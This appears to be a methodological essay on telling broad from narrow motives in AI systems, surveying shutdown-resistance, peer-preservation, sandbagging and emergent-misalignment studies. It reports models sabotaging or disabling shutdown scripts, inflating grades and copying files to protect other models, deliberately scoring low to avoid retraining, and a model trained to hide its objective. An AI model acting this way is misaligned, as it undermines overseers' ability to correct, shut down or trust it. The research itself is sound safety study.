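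Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about what an agent is likely to want or how rational it is, which observation alone can't supply. Langosco and colleagues relied on one when they treated efficient movement towards a place as evidence that the agent wanted to get there. The assumption is reasonable for an agent that avoids enemies and obstacles, and it rules out a secret wish to move left. It is less helpful for ruling out a mild flaw, such as difficulty seeing coins away from a wall. To test for that flaw, an experimenter could make the coins larger. An agent that wants them but has trouble seeing them should then collect more.

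### Using a prior to order the tests

Prior odds can help a researcher decide what to test first. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that a neuron detects dogs, a 30% chance that it detects pets and a 10% chance that it detects animals. Showing it a cat separates the first description from the other two, for an expected gain of 0.97 bits of information. Showing it a wolf separates the third from the other two, for an expected gain of 0.47 bits, so she should start with the cat. The harm a mistake could do also matters, so it may be worth testing early for a hidden trigger even if it is unlikely.

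Prior odds can't replace the test. If the neuron reliably fires at cats, "dog" is too narrow even if the researcher gave it a 60% chance. If nobody can run the test, the researcher should report that both descriptions fit and state the odds separately from the evidence, so that readers with different prior odds can redo the calculation. Amin and Singh note that earlier work on inferring rewards often used rules of thumb to choose among the many rewards that fitted an agent's behaviour. Observing the same agent in a second environment can show that the chosen reward was wrong.

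## Testing for broad and narrow motives in language-model agents

An experimenter can often put a language-model agent in a second environment by rewriting a few lines of its instructions. This makes tests of motive quick to run, but the new lines may change more than the experimenter intends. Researchers have repeatedly had this problem when studying shutdown resistance, in which a model interferes with a mechanism that is about to turn it off.

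### Why a model might resist shutdown

In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave models a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, each model received a message that its computer would shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of the first 100 runs. Three OpenAI models sometimes did so even when the prompt included the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet obeyed that instruction in every run.

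o3 may have a drive to survive, or it may only want to finish its task. It may also be trying to obey a user who has given it two conflicting instructions. The first two explanations correspond to a broad description, "resists shutdown", and a narrow one, "resists a shutdown that would interrupt its task". A shutdown that comes after the task is finished separates them, because only the broad description predicts resistance there. If the instructions are the problem, o3 should stop resisting once the prompt settles which one comes first. Writing down these predictions before the test helps here as it did with the CoinRun agent.

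The three researchers at Palisade Research also tested directly for a survival drive. They added a warning that the computer held the only copy of the model, which would "never run again" after a shutdown. Every model they tested with this warning resisted shutdown more. A survival drive would explain this, but the researchers thought the models had probably recognised the situation as fictional, and a model playing a part might also resist more when the story becomes more dramatic.

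### Google DeepMind's tests

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) describes similar experiments on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to run a command to get each maths problem, then submit all its answers at the end. When it ran the command for the third time, it received a message that the next use would shut it down. If it obeyed its instructions and ran the command again, it would lose the chance to submit its answers.

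The experimenters counted a run as compliant only if the model's next action was to run the command again, so a model that looked through files before complying counted as a failure. Palisade had counted only successful sabotage as a failure. The table gives the results for 1,000 runs in each situation.

| Situation | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| The prompt does not mention shutdown | 7% |
| The prompt warns of a shutdown message and tells the model to comply | 84% |
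| The prompt also puts shutdown above all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, but the model learns that a newer model will replace it after a wipe | 100% |
| The shutdown request comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

In the 93% of runs outside the 7%, Gemini often tried to submit its answers early or save its work rather than sabotage the shutdown. With the warning in place, some failures were more serious, such as renaming the shutdown script or removing the script's permission to run. In those runs, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that it had to find a way to complete the task or at least keep its progress.

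In the last row, where the broad and narrow motives would lead to different behavior, Gemini never resisted in 1,000 runs. (That result would be unlikely if it resisted more than about 0.3% of the time.) o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 of their runs. This counts against "resists shutdown" as a description of these models, at least when someone asks them directly to shut down.

The third row is harder to interpret because the new prompt both set the priority and told the model to keep running the command. The experimenters had noticed that Gemini sometimes stopped acting altogether, apparently because it took this to be the way to accept shutdown. Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may therefore be due to clearer instructions on how to comply.

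Gemini's reasoning also often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. According to a language model's classification of the reasoning, this happened in 33% of the failures without a warning and 89% of those with one.

### When clearer instructions were not enough

Palisade's later study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), covered thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. Some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. The models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, than when it came from the user. This is surprising because OpenAI says it trains its models to give developers' instructions priority.

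Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes how three of the models responded to clearer wording. o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 at first resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction from the user to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when told to allow shutdown even if this interfered with its task, and in 2% when also told that this took priority over literally any other instruction.

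The prompt had already covered the conflict between shutdown and the task, so unclear priorities are a poor explanation for the 67%. Grok 4 may have had an unusually strong tendency to finish what it had started. Google DeepMind used a stricter definition of failure than Palisade, so the way they counted failures doesn't explain why Google DeepMind found 0% and Palisade found 2%. When Google DeepMind's team tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own environment, those prompts also worked less well than the team's own wording.

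Thorstad cautions against generalising from these figures. They come from a single task in which resistance did no significant harm, and most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from one model.

### An instruction can hide a drive

Even perfect compliance leaves room for a survival drive. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model resists whenever

$$s+t>c,$$

where $s$ is the strength of its drive to survive, $t$ is the pull of its unfinished task and $c$ is the pull of the instruction to accept shutdown. Google DeepMind's clearest prompt made $c$ large. Full compliance then shows that $s+t$ was smaller than $c$, but $s$ could still be above zero. Telling the model that a newer one would replace it should have increased $s$ if it had such a drive, though evidently not by enough to exceed $c$. In the test after the task was finished, $t$ was zero, so compliance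 shows that $s$ was weaker than the pull of an ordinary request to shut down.

Google DeepMind accepts that its results are compatible with a mild preference for survival, and argues only that this environment is too sensitive to wording to measure one. A commenter on Palisade's first post suspected that the models were behaving as they do in training, where they earn rewards for completing tasks, and wrote a prompt that awarded points for accepting shutdown. o3, o4-mini and codex-mini then avoided shutdown in at most 1 of 100 runs each, and in at most 2 of 100 when the prompt added that they would never run again. The commenter went further than Google DeepMind, concluding that a drive that gives way whenever the task requires shutdown isn't really a survival instinct. But such a drive could still affect a model's behavior when no instruction opposes it.

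To measure $s$, an experimenter could make $c$ as small as possible, for example by letting the model choose freely between leaving itself running and shutting down when no task is pending. A second group of runs would offer the same choice about an unrelated program, to check whether the model tends to leave any program running. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) instead looks for logical inconsistencies in a model's decisions. If a model approved an upgrade that replaced another system but rejected the same upgrade when it would be the one replaced, the upgrade's merits could not explain the difference.

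### Narrow and general instrumental reasoning

Staying switched on helps with almost any goal. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals will therefore pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding shutdown and acquiring resources. Commenters on Google DeepMind's post debated at length whether the shutdown experiments are evidence of this.

One commenter thought the models probably recognise that shutdown would get in the way of their goals, but currently care more about explicit instructions. If so, a clear instruction would stop them from resisting shutdown, but not from taking other undesirable actions that would help them achieve their goals.

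One of the researchers behind the post replied by distinguishing two kinds of instrumental reasoning. In the narrow kind, the model resists shutdown because shutdown would prevent it from doing its current task. In the general kind, training has left the model with a tendency to preserve itself whenever it has the choice. Narrow reasoning combined with instruction following explains all the results, so the researcher saw no additional evidence in them for the general kind, though the results don't rule it out.

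The commenter denied that there is a separate general kind. A model could resist shutdown in every session without having a goal that lasted between sessions, if it worked out each time that shutdown would interfere with its current task. Its narrow reasoning would become general if it simply applied that reasoning to more tasks.

Both sides can accept the result of the test run after the task was finished, since neither side's argument depends on the model resisting when it has nothing left to do. "Resists shutdown" and "resists a shutdown that would interrupt its task" can be told apart only when the model has no task pending, which is rare for a working agent. Someone deploying the agent might therefore see much the same behaviour under either description, which supports the commenter's point that the narrow kind is dangerous enough.

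They still disagree about how easily people could control the behaviour. The researcher argued that if we can choose a model's goal in each session, we can also give it limits that override the goal, which would make the model a powerful tool and much less worrying than an agent with goals of its own. The commenter expected that developers would have to name each unwanted behaviour separately, and that this would work less well as models were trained on longer tasks.

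An experimenter could test part of this by replacing the specific shutdown instruction with a general one to respect the user's intentions. The researcher did not expect that to be enough in Palisade's environment, because the user's intentions are unclear there and the model sometimes treats disabling the script as the real test.

### Protecting other models

Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, found behaviour that neither self-preservation nor the wish to finish a task explains well. They gave each of eight models a job that, if done properly, would get another AI model shut down. For example, the model might have to grade the other's work when a low grade meant shutdown. The researchers didn't tell the models to protect the other one, but all eight sometimes did. The models inflated grades, disabled the shutdown mechanism or copied the other model's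 files to another server. They did this more often for models that had cooperated with them in the past, in up to 99% of runs.

"Protects itself" is clearly too narrow a description of a model that schemes to protect other models, and "protects AI models" may be too narrow as well. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, lists several explanations that the paper suggests, including role-playing and an overgeneralised concept of harm from safety training. A model with such a concept should also protect people.

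*Peer preservation in LLMs* (2026), a replication, tested this by replacing the AI model with a human employee who would lose their job after a low grade, while keeping the history of cooperation the same. Across four models, the experimenters found no significant difference between the protection rates for the AI and the human. This favours a description at least as broad as "protects colleagues". It does not show that the two rates are equal, and the replication had too few runs to confirm even the size of the original effect. Nobody knows yet how much broader the description should be. If a grader also protected an ordinary spreadsheet program from deletion, for example, "protects colleagues" would be too narrow.

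### Five rules for a test of motive

Kroiz, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives*, drew five rules from building more than twenty environments.

1. The behaviour should have several plausible causes. If the model's reasoning immediately points to one of them, there is little to investigate.
2. The behaviour should be surprising given how developers train models. When a model discloses a company's wrongdoing to an investor, for instance, its training in honesty is an obvious explanation.
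3. The user's intent should be clear. If clarifying the priorities makes the behaviour disappear, it was probably a result of unclear instructions.
4. The environment should not nudge the model. In one environment that broke this rule, a note from an earlier copy of the model told it to leave a file out of its report and explained that this would prevent retraining. A model that left the file out might only have been following the note.
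5. The situation should be one that could really arise. A model that finds the answers to a test in an obvious place may think that it is supposed to use them.

Palisade's environment does well on the first rule and badly on the third. However, as described above, the third rule's check is weak because a strong enough instruction can stop a behaviour whatever caused it. A better clarification removes the misunderstanding without telling the model what to do.

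### The sandbagging case

Kroiz and colleagues tried to test for broad and narrow motives in an experiment on sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. They gave models arithmetic questions and a documentation file. According to the file, the developers would not deploy any model that scored above 50% and would train it to forget arithmetic. DeepSeek R1 can score nearly 100%, but it scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs.

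R1 might have been trying to avoid the retraining. But the prompt also stated that the testers wanted to know whether the model could be deployed. R1's reasoning often quoted this sentence, combined it with the rule about high scores, and concluded that the user wanted a low score.

The experimenters wrote two new versions. Both made the file longer, left out the sentence about deployment, and did not tell R1 to do its best. In one, a comment above the passage on consequences said that it was for developers only and that models should ignore it. In the other, the passage appeared in a log of changes to the file, with a note that the developers had removed it from the main text so that models would not see it during tests, but that the policy still applied.

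R1's rate of low scores fell to 6.5% with the first version and 4.2% with the second, close to its rate when it had an incentive to do well. o3's rate fell from 31.6% to zero. Kroiz and colleagues concluded that confusion about the user's intent entirely explained the sandbagging in both models.

The researchers later softened their conclusion about o3, whose full reasoning they had not been able to read. A researcher who had previously studied o3's sandbagging objected to the original conclusion. One author replied that the evidence was consistent with confusion but "far from conclusive", and regretted the strong wording.

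The objector then produced results from a wider range of prompts. With many prompts that did not mention deployment, o3 still sandbagged when a high score would affect its deployment. It did not sandbag to a significant degree with any prompt when a high score would only lose it points or lead to a spreadsheet update. The author accepted that these results countered the argument that the sentence about deployment had confused o3. The results suggest that o3 sometimes sandbagged to protect its deployment, though perhaps in only a small share of cases. The author remained confident about R1.

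### What else a new prompt changes

One author conceded that a model could read the comment in the first version of the sandbagging test as an instruction not to sandbag. The two new versions removed this source of misunderstanding, but moving the passage into a log may also have made the consequences less noticeable. In that case, even a model that cared about them would have given them less weight.

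In a companion post on methods, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues (2026) describe this as a general difficulty with changing prompts. One of their tests shows how to check for it. They asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors. In the company's documents, Kimi found that the main client was using the product to track an ethnic minority, and it warned the investors in 65% of runs. When they rewrote the documents so that the product tracked vehicles, the rate fell to 35%. They also had Kimi give a reason for each edit to the email. After the change, Kimi no longer cited human rights, as intended, but it also cited other ethical concerns in far fewer runs.

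The same test shows how one motive can hide another. At first, moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden reduced the rate only from 65% to 59%. But after the experimenters removed several other reasons for warning investors, the same move reduced it from 19% to 3%. An experimenter who changed only the country in the original test could easily have concluded that the country didn't matter.

"Objects to the surveillance of minorities" was also too broad a description. With the same documents, Kimi gave the warning in 88% of runs when the email was going to the company's board, 29% when it was going to a reporter and 11% when it was going to landlords. Warning people who had money at stake seems to have been the stronger motive. But the fall to 35% shows that the surveillance mattered too, so a good description would have to mention both.

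Because nobody can look up a model's true motive, *Model Incrimination* (2026) uses agreement between independent experiments as its standard of evidence. Its method is to read the model's reasoning for possible explanations, then test them by changing the environment. This worked well for finding some motives, but showing that a motive was absent was harder. For example, when the experimenters tried to show that another Kimi model did not believe it was going against the user's wishes when it took shortcuts, confounds limited their confidence in the result.

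### Varying several conditions

Larger studies vary several conditions in the same environments. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) used seven workplace tasks designed according to the five rules, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that was usually forbidden. Ten models took the shortcut in 5.1% of 1,680 runs. Blocking the official procedure increased the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. This suggests that the models took forbidden shortcuts mostly when they could not otherwise finish, which fits a narrow description better than a general motive to gain power or survive.

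Two of the conditions avoid the problem of an instruction hiding a drive. Both permit the shortcut, but it helps with the task in only one. A model that takes the shortcut more often when it helps is responding to the shortcut's usefulness, since the rules are the same in both conditions.

In *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute varied twelve conditions across 23 models and more than 600,000 runs. The paper calls six of them strategic because they affect what a model would gain from misbehaving. These six explained about half of the changes in behaviour, and incidental details and instructions that did not affect those incentives explained the rest.

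UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* found that a conflict between the model's goals and those of its operators was one of the most influential conditions, but it does not establish why. The models may have been pursuing their goals against the operators, or the mention of a conflict may only have drawn their attention to the forbidden action.

In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested fifteen models in 142 scenarios where a simulated person let the agent decide something about itself, such as whether to accept shutdown. They found self-preservation in 26.4% of runs. They define it as acting to prevent, delay or reverse the agent's own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, whatever the reason, so the figure includes runs where the agent only wanted to finish a task.

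Their other results help to separate the two motives. The agent blocked the outcome the person wanted in 24% of runs when it faced deletion and in 12% when it faced restriction. Of the eight conditions they varied, only this one reduced the cases in which agents mentioned their own fate, while four others reduced the cases in which agents mentioned the task. We would expect this pattern if agents had both motives, although the reasons a model gives may not be the ones that drive its behavior. Self-preservation rates ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, two models from the same developer.

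## Measuring how far a trained behaviour spreads

Outside researchers can't inspect the training that led o3 to resist shutdown or Kimi to warn investors. They can instead train a behaviour into a model themselves, so that they know every example it learned from. They still have to find out which description of those examples the model learned.

### Insecure code and bad intentions

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. In each example, a user asked for help with a program, and the assistant supplied code with a security hole that the user had not requested and was not warned about. The resulting model also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. It praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar et al., 2026) recounts that it suggested violence as a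 way to make quick cash. Betley and colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment.

Every training example fits both a narrow description, "writes insecure code", and a broad one, "harms the user". A learner that followed the size principle would have favoured the narrow description, because 6,000 examples in a row contained code. GPT-4o evidently learned something broader, but it did not become malicious everywhere. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues counted 20% of answers as misaligned on eight questions they had selected, and 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

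Betley and colleagues trained another model on nearly the same code but changed the users' requests, so that the user now asked for insecure code as material for a security course. Most of the misalignment disappeared. If the code alone had caused it, both models should have misbehaved about equally. The new requests changed the intention that the assistant's answers implied, since hiding a security hole from someone who expects safe code is malicious, while giving a teacher a flawed example is helpful. The comparison therefore favours describing the first set of examples as "harms people who trust it" over "writes code with security holes". Unlike the maze and shutdown tests, which changed the situation in which a finished model acted, this experiment changed the training data, keeping one property and altering another.

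Later results complicate the case for intent. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that GPT-4.1 trained on the teaching version did misbehave on unrelated questions when the prompt contained cues from its training, such as a statement that the task was educational. The stated teaching purpose seems to have made some of the misbehaviour depend on a cue instead of preventing it.

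Nadaf also trained a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on both versions. It gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time after training on the insecure code and 4.5–8.0% after training on the teaching version, so if anything the order was reversed. A finer measurement did detect an effect of intent. On 69% of 75 test prompts, the first step of training on the insecure code pushed the model more strongly towards misaligned answers than the first step on the teaching version did. But the difference was only about 7% of the push the two had in common.

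### The persona explanation

Several researchers explain emergent misalignment by a persona, a consistent character that shows in a model's answers on many topics. On this view, the training examples are evidence about what kind of character is answering, and the model changes its answers everywhere to match. For example, someone who slips security holes into a customer's code would probably give bad medical advice too. An influential version of this explanation comes from OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2026), which used sparse autoencoders to compare models before and after fine-tuning.

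Nadaf looked for such a persona before any harmful training. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct first generated answers in four domains, including code, under a neutral prompt. It then processed each answer twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. The answer's words were identical both times, so any difference in the activations came from the description of the speaker. For each domain, Nadaf summarised these differences as four directions in a 5,120-dimensional activation space. The directions from different domains overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would. Nadaf calls the part they share a persona subspace.

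Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing this subspace from its activations throughout training. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the subspace to the original model, which had received no harmful training, raised its rate of misaligned answers to as much as 45.4%.

This is good evidence that the subspace helps cause the spread. It is much weaker evidence that the narrow behaviour and the broad one are separate, because the model's score for giving the bad advice it was trained to give also fell, from 0.902 to 0.000. Giving reckless advice on one topic may be part of being reckless, or the model may have lost the ability to play any bad character. The narrow and broad results also came from the same judgement of how well aligned the answers were, so anything that improved the answers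 in general would have lowered both. Removing the subspace after training, while the model was answering, eliminated only about a third of the misalignment.

How far a behaviour spreads can depend as much on the training method as on the data. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code in two ways. The model gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and 0.3% of the time with full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights. Nobody could have predicted from the examples alone which description of the behaviour the model would learn.

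Drake and Eberstadt also found that steering a model away from a persona direction during training on bad medical advice made the misalignment worse. It rose from about 19% to 28% in the 32-billion-parameter model and from about 24% to 50% in a smaller one. Nadaf points out that removing the direction stops the model from using it at all, whereas steering pushes the activations past zero to the opposite side, which may give training something to compensate for.

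### Spread as ordinary generalisation

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, think the persona explanation is unnecessary. They argue that the misbehaviour spreads most to prompts that resemble the training data, as one would expect of anything a model learns. To test this, they collected 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. They ran these prompts and the training prompts through the starting model, before any harmful training, and measured the distance

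$$d(x)=1-\frac{h(x)\cdot\bar h}{\|h(x)\|\,\|\bar h\|},$$

where $h(x)$ is the list of activations for prompt $x$ at one layer and $\bar h$ is the average list for the training data. The distance is 0 when the two point in the same direction and grows as they diverge.

A language model scored the harmfully trained models' answers from 0 to 100 for evil. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance into groups of up to 20 and averaged the scores in each group. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the average rank correlation between distance and evil was −0.73, so answers to more distant prompts tended to score lower for evil. Before the harmful training, the average correlation was only −0.07.

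The figure of −0.73 is based on group averages, which hide how much individual prompts differ. It also comes from the layer that gave the best result for each model, although the trend appeared at many layers. In three of the four training sets, those with bad advice about medicine, finance and sport, distance is confounded with how open-ended the prompts are. Open-ended prompts lay closer to this training data, and they may also leave more room for a harmful answer. Distance still predicted the results for the insecure code, which didn't have this problem.

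Li and colleagues also rewrote training examples without changing their content, for instance by turning a piece of bad medical advice into a computer function that returned the same advice. The code format produced 52.5% less misalignment on average than the advice format. Because the intention behind the examples stayed the same, this result counts against the view that intention alone explains the misalignment.

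Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, asked why a fine-tuned model answers some questions much worse than others, and tested three possible influences:

- **The training schedule**, which sets how much the model changes at each step, made little difference. On sets of at least 200 questions, runs that had learned the training data equally well or better were never more than about 4 points out of 100 safer. On only 24 questions the gap reached 17 points, which they put down to the small sample.
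- **The starting model** mattered somewhat. Scores for the version that existed before any safety training had a correlation of about 0.3 with scores for the misaligned version on the same questions. The activations that a question produced before the harmful training predicted between 20% and 50% of the variation in scores afterwards.
- **The training data** mattered too. If a question's activations overlapped more with those of the training prompts, training changed them in a more similar way. At a middle layer, overlap explained 84% of the variation in that similarity, compared with 3% for overlap with random directions. At the last layer it explained only 26%.

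The third result fits the argument from distance, but it concerns changes inside the model, not how badly it behaved. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, connect the two more directly. They argue that a network stores its features in overlapping directions, so strengthening one feature also strengthens its neighbours. When they removed the training examples nearest to features for toxic content, misalignment fell by 34.5%, much more than when they removed examples at random.

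### Where the explanations conflict

One of Li and colleagues' two main arguments against a general evil persona is that different training sets don't all push a model in the same direction. In one model, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1, but those for bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice increased its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%.

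This conflicts with Nadaf's findings less than it seems to. The three trained models in which Nadaf found a common direction were all trained on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, and Li and colleagues agree that such models resemble one another. Nadaf's case for including code rests mainly on how the original model processes reckless and cautious speakers, not on a comparison with a model trained to write insecure code.

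The second argument is that models behave differently when told to be evil than when they are fine-tuned. With the instruction, their answers showed almost no relation to distance on average, with a correlation of −0.08. But the four models' correlations ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, so a prompted persona's behaviour could also vary with distance. The instruction is also present in every conversation, whereas fine-tuning may produce a persona that appears mostly in contexts similar to the training data. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn such "conditional personas".

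The persona may therefore explain what spreads, while distance from the training data explains how strongly it spreads to a given prompt. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by finding prompts that are far from the training data but strongly activate the persona subspace. The persona explanation predicts harmful answers to these prompts, while distance alone predicts few.

### Flaws left out of the training

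Emergent misalignment surprised its discoverers, but researchers can also plan a test of generality before training a model. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2025 with a model they built for an auditing exercise, in which four teams investigated its hidden objective. The objective concerned reward models, which score a language model's answers during training as a stand-in for human judgement. A flawed reward model gives high scores to answers people would not want.

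The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about 52 such flaws. *Diff Mining* (2026) gives the example that reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate, even when it is unsuitable. The researchers then trained the model to exploit all but a few of the flaws. One they left out was that reward models prefer Spanish answers that contain a colour word. The model had read about this flaw but had not been trained to put colour words in its Spanish answers.

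Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit some of the flaws in a reward model. Afterwards, the model might have had only a list of habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, or it might have been trying to do whatever the reward model favours. Both descriptions predict that the model would exploit the flaws used in this training. Only the broader one predicts that the training would also make the model exploit the flaws left out of it, and they found that it did.

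Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the work with Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, keeping five flaws out of the exploit training. They also tested flaws that appeared in none of the documents by having the model read a news article that revealed a new preference of a reward model and then answer a question about something else. In control articles, the preference belonged to a mathematician or an academic reviewer instead. These two tests allow for a third description of intermediate generality.

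| Flaw | A list of habits | Whatever the documents said reward models favour | Whatever the reward model favours | Result for Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the documents and the exploit training | Exploits it | Exploits it | Exploits it | Exploited more after training |
| In the documents only | No increase | Exploits it | Exploits it | Exploited more after training |
| Only in a news article in the prompt | No increase | No increase | Exploits it | Small increase over the control, within the margin of error |

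The intermediate description fits Llama best. The behaviour spread somewhat further in Anthropic's original model, a version of Claude Haiku. During its training, the gap between preferences attributed to reward models and those attributed to others grew by 11 percentage points.

The result for Llama also depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues trained it. The table shows results from training on pairs of answers, one of which exploited more flaws than the other. When the model instead learned only by imitating the answers that exploited the most flaws, it exploited the trained flaws more than it had after reading the documents, but the held-out flaws less. The researchers suspect that their filter missed some examples whose answers could have exploited a held-out flaw but didn't. Imitating those answers would have taught the model not to exploit the held-out flaws.

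In a final stage, Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama to conceal what it was doing, and its rate of confession under automated questioning fell to nearly zero. It kept exploiting the flaws, so the held-out cases still showed how far the behaviour had spread, which asking the model about its objective would not have done.

### From two labels to a curve

Held-out cases are most informative when they lie at several distances from the training data. For a model trained on insecure code, the nearest might be new programming tasks, followed by questions about computer security, requests for medical advice and small talk. The experimenter should set these cases aside before training and measure their distances using the starting model's activations, because training changes the activations. The experimenter should also choose which layer to measure in advance, to avoid picking whichever one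 gives the neatest curve.

Intuition is a poor substitute for these measurements. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, strengthened each of 24 traits in turn and measured the effect on the others. The typical side effect was about a quarter the size of the intended one, but it was hard to predict which traits would be affected. For example, training a model to be cooperative made it more willing to comply with harmful requests. Predictions by Claude Opus 5.5 had a correlation of only about 0.35 with the results, while the results of running the same training on other models had a correlation of 0.71.

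Prompts can resemble the training data in format as well as in topic. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 25% when asked to answer as a Python string. In another experiment, one fifth of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", but did so 8.7% of the time when the trip was a fishing trip. A curve that covered only ordinary wording would have missed both effects, so the experimenter should draw a second curve for prompts that share the format or incidental details of the training data.

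Li and colleagues' distance measure may not detect such cues. When they paraphrased a prompt or added a few random words or characters to the end of it, the harmfulness of the answers changed substantially, but distance hardly predicted the changes.

How far a behaviour spreads also depends on the setting in which it was trained. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained 120 models on behaviours such as mentioning goblins, each under one of 15 system prompts. They measured narrowness as the rate of the behaviour under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts. Behaviours stayed narrower when the training prompt had activations further from those of the model's default character, with average correlations of 0.72 and 0.59 in the two models they used. But this score alone can't distinguish a behaviour that spread everywhere from one the model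 barely learned, because the difference between the rates is small in both cases.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, show how to take the strength of learning into account. They trained five models to give unsafe or flattering answers in one domain, then compared the rate there, $p_{\text{in}}$, with the rate in another domain, $p_{\text{out}}$. The two rates roughly followed

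$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}})=\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Each pair of domains had its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which were similar for most models and training settings.

Suppose, with invented values, that $\alpha=-0.5$ and $\beta=0.6$. A model that gives unsafe answers to 84% of medical questions would give them to about 54% of questions about home repairs. If weaker training reduced the medical rate to 16%, the home-repair rate would fall to about 14%. The second model would give fewer unsafe answers about home repairs only because it learned less. Experimenters should therefore compare how far a behaviour spreads in two models at the same rate in the training domain.

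Some changes to training affect the spread itself. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the last three layers on unsafe medical advice, $\beta$ for home repairs was 0.37, compared with 0.63 for the first three. The rate of flattery, however, was about the same outside the training domain as inside it, whichever layers they trained. In one of their models, the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning changed $\beta$ by at most 0.13, whereas it made a large difference in Drake and Eberstadt's work with insecure code. The two studies used different training data and models of different sizes, so both results may be right.

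Each point on the curve also needs a comparison. Domingues and colleagues test every model before and after its harmful training. For twelve of their thirteen training sets, they also train a second model on the same prompts with harmless answers. They discard incoherent answers, so that a damaged model doesn't count as a malicious one, and they report eight kinds of misbehaviour separately. Models with nearly the same overall rate misbehaved in quite different ways, so a curve for deception may differ greatly from a curve for dangerous advice.

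Suppose a model trained on bad medical advice gives harmful answers to 80% of new medical questions, 40% of questions about home repairs and 2% of questions about history, while a control model trained on good medical advice stays at 1% on all three. The description "gives bad medical advice" leaves out the harmful answers about home repairs, and "gives bad advice" predicts far more harmful answers about history than the model gives. The researcher should report the three rates alongside the control's rates and each topic's distance from the training data, and then test more topics between home repairs and history to find where the behaviour stops.

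## Scoring a feature description for being too narrow or too broad

A researcher who labels a unit inside a network can score how well the label matches the unit's activity on many inputs. Some common metrics give a perfect score to a label that is far too broad, and others to one that is too narrow.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* illustrates both problems with an imaginary neuron that responds only to pets. Suppose we have six images, which show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. If we write 1 for an image that strongly activates the neuron and 0 for one that doesn't, the neuron's activity is $a=(1,1,1,0,0,0)$. We can write each label $c$ in the same way, with a 1 for every image that fits it. Three common measures compare the two lists:

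$$\text{recall}=\frac{a\cdot c}{\|a\|_1},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{a\cdot c}{\|c\|_1},\qquad \text{IoU}=\frac{a\cdot c}{\|a\|_1+\|c\|_1-a\cdot c}.$$

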